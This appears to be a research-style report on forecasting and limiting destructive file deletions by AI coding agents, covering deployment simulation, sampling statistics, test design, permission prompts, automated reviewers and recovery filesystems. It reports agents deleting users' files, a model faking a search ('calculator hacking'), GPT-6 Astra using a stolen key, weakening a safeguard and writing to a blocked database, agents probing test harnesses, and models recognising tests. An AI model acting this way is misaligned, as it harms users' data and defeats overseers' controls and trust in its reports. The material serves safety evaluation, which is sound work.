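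To avoid such mismatches, Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying the population, the exposure, the harm and the period before counting anything. For example, a developer might ask how many Codex sessions with full access on a personal computer without a backup end in the permanent loss of a user's files each month. The total number of sessions and the number that end in a loss then have to come from the same set of sessions.

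Even a correct comparison of rates doesn't prove that a setting causes the errors, since people may choose full access for riskier jobs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* gives a formula for how strong a hidden factor like this would have to be to explain the difference. If errors were twice as common under full access, the factor would need to be linked to both full access and errors by a ratio of at least 3.4 to explain the whole difference. Large cleanup jobs could conceivably be linked that strongly to both. Whether the setting causes the errors affects predictions of how many losses a change of settings would prevent, but not estimates of where the losses fall.

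Loss records also go out of date as agents improve. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn insurers of this because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose using performance tests as a partial substitute for claims history when setting prices. A developer preparing to release a new model has the same problem. Telemetry from the old model shows which configurations people use, but only tests can give a first estimate of how often the new model will make destructive errors in those configurations.

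## Testing dangerous configurations before release

A developer can get that first estimate by rerunning sessions people had with the old model, using the new one instead. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and used it to produce the severity figures in the GPT-5.6 system card. The method predicts fairly common faults well, but a wiped home folder is far too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. To find one, a developer has to run risky sessions much more often than they occur in real use, on a machine with files the agent could delete.

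### Deployment simulation, step by step

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in five steps:

1. The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
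3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, in practice a prompt for a grading model, and counts how often each occurs. That share is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

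Suppose a user asked the old model to tidy up a project. The simulation keeps the request and everything before it, throws away the old model's reply and generates a new one. In a chat the reply is text, but an agent's reply can also include hundreds of commands, each depending on the results of the previous ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts, lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content, but did not track file deletion.

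For disallowed content, they could compare the forecasts with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%), which is close to chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27.

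Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not clearly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot. Developers most need to know about those categories, though nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

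The simulation was furthest off on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing the previous model's rate of 11 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. If the error were destructive, a 21-fold underestimate would mean 21 losses a month where one was forecast.

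To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations. The model and prompts now matched reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing this run with the original forecast isolated the effect of using prompts written for the previous model. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had run the model through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

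These results cover a narrow range of use. Williams and colleagues excluded Codex, the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The 92% figure therefore comes entirely from chat conversations, in which the model had no shell on the user's computer. An agent's environment is much harder to copy, and the method's worst errors arose there.

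### Simulating an agent's tools

A simulation of a coding agent has to supply the result of every command the agent runs. An unreleased model acting on live systems might do the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate each command's output.

They used about 120,000 Codex sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The simulating model had four aids:

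- the original session, from which it could copy the result of an identical command
- the project's code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands that needed no network
- a database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judging model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulator is. When OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, this way with a newer judge, the judge chose the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time.

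For file deletions, the main weakness is that the container holds the project's code, but there is no sign that it holds the employee's photographs or tax returns. If the new model ran `rm -rf "$HOME"` there, it would destroy almost nothing, and a grader could overlook the deletion. A language model that simulates the commands' output could also easily be wrong about whether `HOME` keeps its new value from one command to the next.

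### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used simulated tools again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the company took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, each with at least one tool call, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them all in the real Codex harness. A monitoring model graded the results from 0 to 4, on a scale similar to the one in the GPT-5.6 card.

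| Result | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises this as roughly half as many higher-severity flags. The difference is too large to be sampling error. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate on tasks like these is probably between 31% and 70% of Sol's.

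The absolute rates are less reliable. By Vaughan's reading, the GPT-5.6 card reported a severity-3 rate of 0.019% for Sol, a seventh of the figure here. The tasks were different, and OpenAI had since expanded the categories it tracks from 6 to 11. A developer can use figures like these to compare two models on the same tasks, but should not multiply them by the number of users to predict total losses.

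The comparison also doesn't show how often Astra deletes files. OpenAI describes four of Astra's severe cases, none of which involved a deleted file. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In the others, it weakened a safeguard on live deployments, wrote directly to a database after the normal route had been blocked, and gave a scheduled helper more permissions than the job needed. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so a model can improve overall while getting worse in one respect.

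OpenAI's monitor checks for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. This works well for catching a model that knowingly exceeds its instructions, but may work poorly for the `HOME` mistake, because a model about to make it would write that it was removing a temporary folder, which looks careful.

Astra could have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than the other model. The check can't exclude tasks on which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down. OpenAI also repeats the GPT-5.6 card's warning that results from internal use do not directly measure safety outside the company.

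### Why a uniform sample misses the tail

In the earlier three-configuration example, 5% of sessions were unprotected and full access led to 20 destructive errors per million sessions. A uniform sample of 100,000 sessions would include 5,000 unprotected ones, in which the developer should expect 0.1 errors and would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need to sample about 3 million sessions, 55 times as many as in the Astra comparison.

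OpenAI acknowledges that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The errors in the example's unprotected sessions fall below that limit, since they occur once in a million sessions overall and a session usually contains several messages. The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds that occurred at least 29 times per million, assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared ten times.

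As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of runs. Neither Astra nor Sol received a severity-4 flag in 54,218 tasks, which rules out rates above about 55 per million. If a million people each ran one such task a day, a rate just below that limit would mean about 55 failures a day.

Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest that future versions oversample conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the oversampling.

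### Stratified sampling and importance weights

In stratified sampling, the tester divides sessions into groups, or strata, and decides how many runs to give each. The risky groups get far more than their share. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small region and then count each of their answers for less. The correction is simple:

Estimated failure rate = Σ Wₕ × (kₕ ÷ nₕ)

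Here *Wₕ* is the share of real sessions in group *h*, *nₕ* is the number of test runs in that group, and *kₕ* is the number of those runs that failed.

Importance weighting is a more general version that gives each run its own weight. If session *x* has probability *p(x)* in real use and *q(x)* in the test, its weight is *p(x)* ÷ *q(x)*. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. If risky sessions make up 2% of real use and half of the test, each risky run has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and each ordinary run has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96.

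Suppose a model makes 20 destructive errors per million sessions, all of them in the 2% of sessions that involve a recursive deletion (a command that removes a folder and everything inside it). The error rate within that 2% is one in 1,000. A developer who runs 100,000 recursive-deletion sessions will see about 100 failures, and the formula gives an overall rate of 0.02 × (100 ÷ 100,000), or 20 per million. With random variation, the estimate would usually fall between 16 and 24 per million.

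A uniform sample of the same size would contain about two failures, with a 14% chance of none, and the developer would need 5 million such runs to collect 100. A hundred failures are also much more useful than two for fixing the model, because engineers can look for patterns in them. They might find, for instance, that a third begin with a change to `HOME`.

Choosing test runs by task also makes it affordable to test on realistic machines, which cost more to set up than a container. If errors occur in 20 of every million unprotected sessions, a developer needs about 150,000 runs on an unprotected machine for a 95% chance of seeing one. If those errors occur only in the 2% of sessions that involve recursive deletions, about 3,000 runs drawn from those sessions give the same chance.

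Neyman allocation is a standard statistical rule for dividing test runs between groups. To estimate total losses as precisely as possible, the developer gives each group runs in proportion to its share of real use multiplied by the standard deviation of its loss per session. In the three-configuration example, full access without backups would get about 90% of the runs, although it accounts for 5% of sessions. The other two groups would get about 5% each. This result comes close to supporting the conclusion that developers should test on the people at risk instead of the average user. However, the rule works only if the developer's guesses about error rates and losses are roughly right.

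### When the failures are somewhere else

Weighting corrects for sessions the developer ran too often, but it can't account for failures in kinds of sessions the developer never ran. Suppose a test covers only sessions with recursive deletion and estimates 20 errors per million, while the model causes another 10 per million by overwriting files in other sessions. The true rate is 30 per million, but the test still gives 20. Running more of the same sessions would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

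The developer could also set aside some runs for other sessions. If it gives 80,000 runs to recursive deletions and 20,000 to other sessions, the first group still yields a good estimate of 20 failures per million sessions. The second will most likely yield no failures, because the expected number is 0.2. By the rule of three, that result would still allow for up to 147 further failures per million sessions overall. Lowering that limit to 20 per million would take about 147,000 runs on the other sessions.

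The developer also has to define the groups by facts it knows before the run. A new model may delete things where its predecessor did not, so the groups shouldn't be limited to old sessions in which the old model deleted a folder, even though those are the easiest to choose. Kudish's files disappeared in a cleanup that Sol started without being asked. A sample containing only sessions in which GPT-5.5 deleted something could have missed that.

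A developer could guard against this by testing in two stages. It would first run a uniform sample of tasks in ordinary containers, which are cheap, to find out where the new model requests recursive deletions. If the model does so in 2% of sessions, 10,000 runs would turn up about 200 cases. The developer could then identify the kinds of task involved and run many more of them on realistic machines.

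If the weights are wrong, the estimate will be too. If recursive deletions occur in 4% of real sessions instead of 2%, the correct figure is 40 per million. Shares like this can change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that many misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, and suggest sampling from the most recent conversations. Even recent conversations can't represent the use of a product that doesn't exist yet. ChatGPT Work appeared on the same day as GPT-5.6's general release, so OpenAI had no conversations from ChatGPT Work users to replay.

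Selecting by permission mode has the same weakness. In a post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first installed and used the Codex desktop app, and that the session did not have full access. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but a test limited to full access could not reproduce a case like this.

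### The 48,000 files lost through a directory junction

Tests need realistic environments as well as the right sessions, because an agent in an empty container can do almost no damage. The developer who lost files through a Windows junction in September 2026 had a much more complicated machine. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

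Claude Code was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data and completed most of the work successfully, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. It ran into trouble when refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

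The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted the files it found, instead of removing the junctions and leaving the linked folders intact. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 48,218 (87%) belonged to the live project and the rest to the mirror. The script also damaged the folder that holds the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

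A standard test in a Linux container would probably have missed this, because the usual Linux command for deleting a folder removes a link without deleting what it leads to. A search for known deletion commands could also have missed it, because the agent put the deletions in a script. The developer could not have relied on Claude Code's built-in sandbox either, which Antipov notes does not work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows.

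### A realistic test machine

The test machine should therefore resemble a computer that somebody has used for years. Each of these features comes from a reported loss:

| Feature | Reported loss | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A home folder with documents, photographs, settings and keys | Home folders deleted in July 2026 | Missing files anywhere in the home folder |
| Work not yet committed to Git | Three Claude Code losses in April and May 2026 | Changed or missing work, even if Git reports a clean project |
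| A copy of a project with links back to the original | The 48,000 files | Missing files outside the copy |
| Documents and Downloads moved to a second drive | About 240 GB deleted by Codex | Missing files on every drive |
| Test settings that point to a "live" database | Lemos's customer data | Missing rows |

The second row comes from *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, in which yurukusa found reports from three unrelated users that the agent had destroyed their uncommitted work with Git commands. Git can't restore changes that nobody has committed, so a project can look tidy after losing a day's work. The fourth row comes from the opening post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, written by a user who had moved several personal folders to a larger drive. An agent there can easily mistake personal folders for spare storage.

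In most runs, the agent should not have access to a backup. If it can restore the files itself, a grader that looks only at the end of the session may miss that it deleted them. In a few runs, the developer could attach a backup drive to see whether the agent deletes that too. The tester needs a separate snapshot of the whole machine to reset it between runs, stored where the agent can't reach it.

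The test files can be small and fake. A few thousand documents with believable names and dates should be enough. The tester can record a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, and compare checksums before and after a run to find overwritten files as well as deleted ones. Detecting overwrites matters because Zhong and colleagues found that overwriting and other writes were involved in 44% of the incidents and attacks they studied, while deletion was involved in 39%. Among the reports where they could tell whether users had recovered, 23% described a total loss and 17% a partial one, such as work not yet committed.

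The tasks should give the agent chances to make the mistakes without telling it to make them. OpenAI notes in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations. Other useful tasks are running a project's tests in a temporary home folder, refreshing a mirror, and handing a cleanup to a subagent. Every task needs a safe way to finish it, because otherwise a failure doesn't show whether the agent would choose a safe method when one exists.

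Nobody should run such tests on a computer they care about. One developer lost an entire home folder that way, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The headline also reports that a safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before a "variable collision" caused the deletion. Developers whose products can switch models mid-session should therefore test the fallback model too.

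The test machine needs fake passwords and a closed network as well as fake files. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its tests after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems.

### Tests that the model recognises

A home folder that looks used also makes the test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked it which came from tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests, including widely used coding benchmarks. The conventional tests were often easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

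The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it knows someone is watching, but it can also behave worse in a test. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. An agent that thinks a home folder is fake has little reason to check a path before deleting it. A bare test machine could therefore make the error rate look too low or too high.

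Recognizing a test probably affects some of a model's errors more than others. A model could easily hold back from an unrequested cleanup if it suspected a test. But if it has misunderstood how the shell handles `HOME`, trying to look good won't by itself prevent the mistake, though it might lead the model to check its work more thoroughly. A developer can check how recognizable the test is by giving a judging model records from the test machine and from real sessions, and asking it to tell them apart. If it nearly always can, the error rate in the test is a weak guide to real use.

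### Benchmarks of destructive actions

Sol's score of 0.83 came from OpenAI's longest-running published measure, which tests whether a model leaves a user's changes alone. Scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a table from the GPT-5.3-Codex card that OwnYourAI reproduces. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarded it for not undoing them. The last increase shows that training can reduce a specific destructive behavior. But the test measures the same behavior that the training targeted, so a high score does not show that the model is careful with files in other situations.

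For Astra, OpenAI also tested both models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Both scored 0.0% when given the confirmation policy that users get by default, which sets out when the model should ask the user before acting. Sol had wiped home folders in July, but these tests took place in applications such as email and project management, where it had little opportunity to repeat the `HOME` mistake.

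Researchers outside the AI companies can't replay private sessions. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They caution that public data would need separate validation for agents. Outside researchers have mostly built their own tasks instead.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) detects unrequested deletions by comparing the files in a project before and after the agent's run. This catches deletions by any method, including a script. But the comparison counts one missing file the same as a thousand. It also covers only the project, so an agent that finished its task and then deleted every file in the home folder outside the project could pass.

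*InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing and running servers. Reviewers raised 27 flags in 515 trials with recorded actions. Three were for destructive operations on files, including deleting live data from a database the agent was supposed to repair, and 22 were for probing the software that ran the test. The researchers kept incomplete records of the actions they judged harmless, so they warn that a configuration without flags is not necessarily safe.

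Most benchmarks also run each task only a few times, which *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues is a basic flaw. If an agent does damage in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. The paper's 20 tasks come from customer service and IT support, and it counts only irreversible changes outside the agent's instructions as damage. It treats a change made without required approval as irreversible even if someone could technically undo it, because resetting a database field doesn't supply the missing approval. By this definition, an agent that deletes the wrong file after the user has authorised the deletion has failed its task without causing damage, so a developer estimating users' losses would have to count such failures too.

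What the agent does after a mistake also affects the size of the loss. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) starts agents on Linux desktops in 50 situations where an agent has already done harm, such as exposing personal data or misconfiguring a system, and has people judge which of two recovery attempts is better. A test on a lived-in machine could also continue past the first deletion, to see whether the agent stops, tells the user and leaves the disk alone. Writing new files can overwrite deleted ones that recovery software might still have saved. In the September case, Claude Code told the developer plainly that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

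## Choosing defaults and limits for full access

Tests before release will miss some destructive mistakes, so the developer also has to decide how much a mistake can destroy. Strict defaults protect the users who keep them, but their interruptions lead some users to switch to full access. A stricter default can therefore increase total losses.

A tighter sandbox can increase the total loss if it leads even a small share of users to switch to full access. In the earlier three-configuration example, sandboxed sessions lose 5 hours of work per million, while full-access sessions lose 1,575, averaged over people with and without backups. Suppose the developer tightens the sandbox and halves its error rate, which prevents two hours of lost work across the 800,000 sandboxed sessions. If the extra interruptions lead users to switch more than about one in 630 of those sessions to full access, the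 total loss goes up.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them. Many users say they don't read prompts closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

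*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

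| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model passed on doubtful actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the first group, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. The stakes were imaginary. One of the seven actions was a harmless call to the airport that most people approved. Excluding that call, the first group blocked 68%.

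The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most actions, so fatigue alone doesn't explain these results. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the second group for approval, and people still approved 46% of them. The third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of prompts. The evidence that people become less careful over time is weaker, and comes mainly from Salerno's respondents, a third of whom said they had.

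*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. This finding comes from a simulation that assumes each prompt makes the next approval more likely.

The remaining prompts also have to be understandable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge what would happen. Most people could answer "Delete 48,218 files outside this project?" even if they know nothing about shell commands.

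### Four ways to limit the damage

| Option | Protection | Friction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Depends on the user's attention and knowledge | A stop before most edits and commands | The user approves a harmful command |
| Sandbox | Strong for files outside it | A stop whenever the agent needs to leave it | It blocks ordinary work, so the user turns it off |
| Automated review | Catches many unauthorised actions | Very few stops | The reviewer misjudges what the user authorised |
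| Full access with lasting limits | Covers the kinds of loss the limits address | Almost none | The loss is of a kind the limits don't cover |

A sandbox is the only one of these that doesn't depend on someone's judgement at the time, but it often interferes with the work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their reports partly to poorly fitted sandboxes, such as ones that blocked test suites or access to a graphics processor. Other strict settings have the same effect. One Cursor user turned off its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

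Developers can combine the options, as Codex does with its sandbox and automated review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that turning on the reviewer gives the agent no new permissions. Vaughan reports that OpenAI made the Codex sandbox fail closed in August, so a command doesn't run if its protection can't start.

The developer's default will apply to many people who never think about it, like the OpenClaw users whose Docker configuration opened their agent to other machines. The default therefore has to be safe for someone who doesn't know it exists.

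### Error rates of auto mode and Auto-review

An automated reviewer can approve something it should have refused, or refuse something harmless. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Claude Code's auto mode handles this in two stages. A fast first check is deliberately suspicious, and a second check reasons about anything the first one flags. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the second stage:

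| Stages used | Harmless actions refused | Real unauthorised actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% |

Per 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts wrong refusals from 850 to 40, but it lets through about two and a half times as many unauthorised actions. Anthropic considers this a large improvement for people who would otherwise bypass prompts, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every command. A developer could also vary the strictness by action. For example, wrongly refusing to let the agent delete a folder outside the project does little harm, so the stricter first check's decision could be final for those deletions.

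OpenAI measured its reviewer differently. Trębacz and colleagues found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. It therefore wrongly refused at most 0.9%, and probably fewer, because users approve some things they shouldn't. On synthetic cases, it wrongly approved 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of actions resulting from prompt injection. When the prompt injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer wrongly approved 9.8%. The researchers say it allowed most of these because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that colleagues often agreed.

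The two companies' figures don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic used 52 real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones. Neither test measured how often the reviewer would stop an agent from deleting a home folder by mistake.

Both products limit how many times an agent can be refused. Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. In an interactive session, auto mode goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules the user has written, such as one that allows all Python commands, which matters because such rules are common.

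Anthropic has added to the list of actions the reviewer blocks by default. According to its current documentation, these include permanently destroying files that existed before the session and force-deleting a folder named by a variable whose value the reviewer can't determine. The second resembles the mistake that caused the loss of home folders in July.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what the user allowed

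*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) found far higher error rates. The researchers gave 128 tasks each to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up stored files and branches (separate lines of work in a project). Each task had a hidden answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change.

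| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% |

On these tasks, the reviewers could hardly tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Codex's reviewer refused 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the rows can't be used to rank the reviewers.

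Most of the errors stem from incomplete requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows only the user's own files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved many of them too.

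Yang and colleagues tried three remedies on the recorded actions. One, a stronger reviewing model, didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a refusal. Claude Code's wrong refusals on a separate set of harmless actions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. Another remedy, giving reviewers more information about the files and jobs, didn't reduce misses overall.

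Adding a sentence to the request that stated its scope reduced both kinds of error. For example, the sentence could say that the agent may delete only files owned by Alex and belonging to one component. Misses on the 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong refusals fell to 2% or 3%. Extra information became useful once the scope was clear. In a common test across several models, the share of out-of-scope actions approved fell from 58% to 9% with the scope statement, then to 2% when the reviewer could also read the results of earlier commands. The agents also behaved better, attempting no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated.

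The researchers took these statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and Yan's participants mostly put off the decision when asked to set rules in advance. The harness could instead draft a scope from the request and ask the user to confirm it before work starts. Nobody in these studies tested that, but in *Options, Not Clicks*, users granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often when the system was designed to offer them, which hints that they would cooperate.

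The study is more relevant to some of the losses described earlier than to others. A clear scope might prevent errors like GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines, but no user should have to tell an agent not to delete the home folder.

### Recoverability under full access

Some people will choose full access whatever the default is. The developer can still make their losses recoverable, using limits that rarely interrupt anyone.

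A check on deletion targets examines what a command would delete before the command runs. According to Anthropic, the check that Claude Code keeps in `bypassPermissions` protects the home folder, the folder the agent is working in, top-level system folders and external drives. A project's settings file can't switch it off, so opening someone else's project doesn't remove the protection.

A holding area works like the Trash, but for files the agent deletes. The system moves them to a protected folder, which the agent must not be able to empty, and deletes them permanently after, say, 30 days. Moving files within one drive is almost instant and needs no extra space, but a user who asked the agent to free up space won't get any until the files are permanently deleted.

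A snapshot preserves a drive's contents at one moment. A copy-on-write filesystem writes changed data to a new place instead of over the old data, so a snapshot takes up almost no space until files change. AkitaOnRails (2026), in *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?*, notes that Macs with Time Machine turned on take a snapshot every hour and keep the last 24 hours' worth on the drive. If Time Machine was on, an hourly snapshot would have saved nearly everything Shumer lost. Snapshots don't protect against a failed drive, so AkitaOnRails also copies files to a network drive every night. That drive is mounted on the same computer, so the copies are safe from the agent only if it lacks permission to change them.

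| Limit | Deleted home folder | Overwritten file | Emptied online database | Leaked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on deletion targets | Stops it, if it recognises the command | No help | No help | No help |
| Holding area | Restores it | No help | No help | No help |
| Snapshot | Restores the last saved version | Restores the last saved version | No help | No help |

All three protect only the user's machine, so an online database needs its own backups.

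### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built a more thorough version of this idea after studying 290 reports of agents losing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of vulnerabilities. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then used an AI agent for the labelling and reviewed its work.

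The model was a factor in 168 of the reports, weaknesses in the harness in 218, and the way users approved actions in 105. Many reports involved more than one of these. Where the outcome was known, 31% of users recovered their files easily and 29% with considerable effort. The rest permanently lost some or all of them.

The researchers concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files, so they moved the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. They call theirs YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", a common name for running an agent without prompts. It does three things:

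- It holds back every change. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real, but the original files stay as they were until the user accepts the result.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and go back.
- It can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a key. Nobody can undo a leak, so this check has to come first.

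Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes the home folder. YoloFS records the folder as deleted and hides it from the agent, but leaves the real folder unchanged. The agent then sees thousands of deleted files in its list of changes and can return to the previous snapshot. Only the user can accept changes, so if the agent doesn't go back, the user can still reject the deletion at the end.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that also deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the task, and the original files survived only because YoloFS was still holding the changes back.

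No real user reviewed those three. Someone who accepts everything at the end of a long session would have lost the files, just as someone who approves every prompt would. A single review is less tiring than hundreds of prompts, but it may cover thousands of changes. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so a strange deletion was easy to spot.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 responses from the user per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Codex, using its own sandbox, also needed 0.4 responses. YoloFS therefore requires about as much from the user as a good sandbox does, and its advantage is better recovery. It runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't yet help most people who keep personal files on a laptop.

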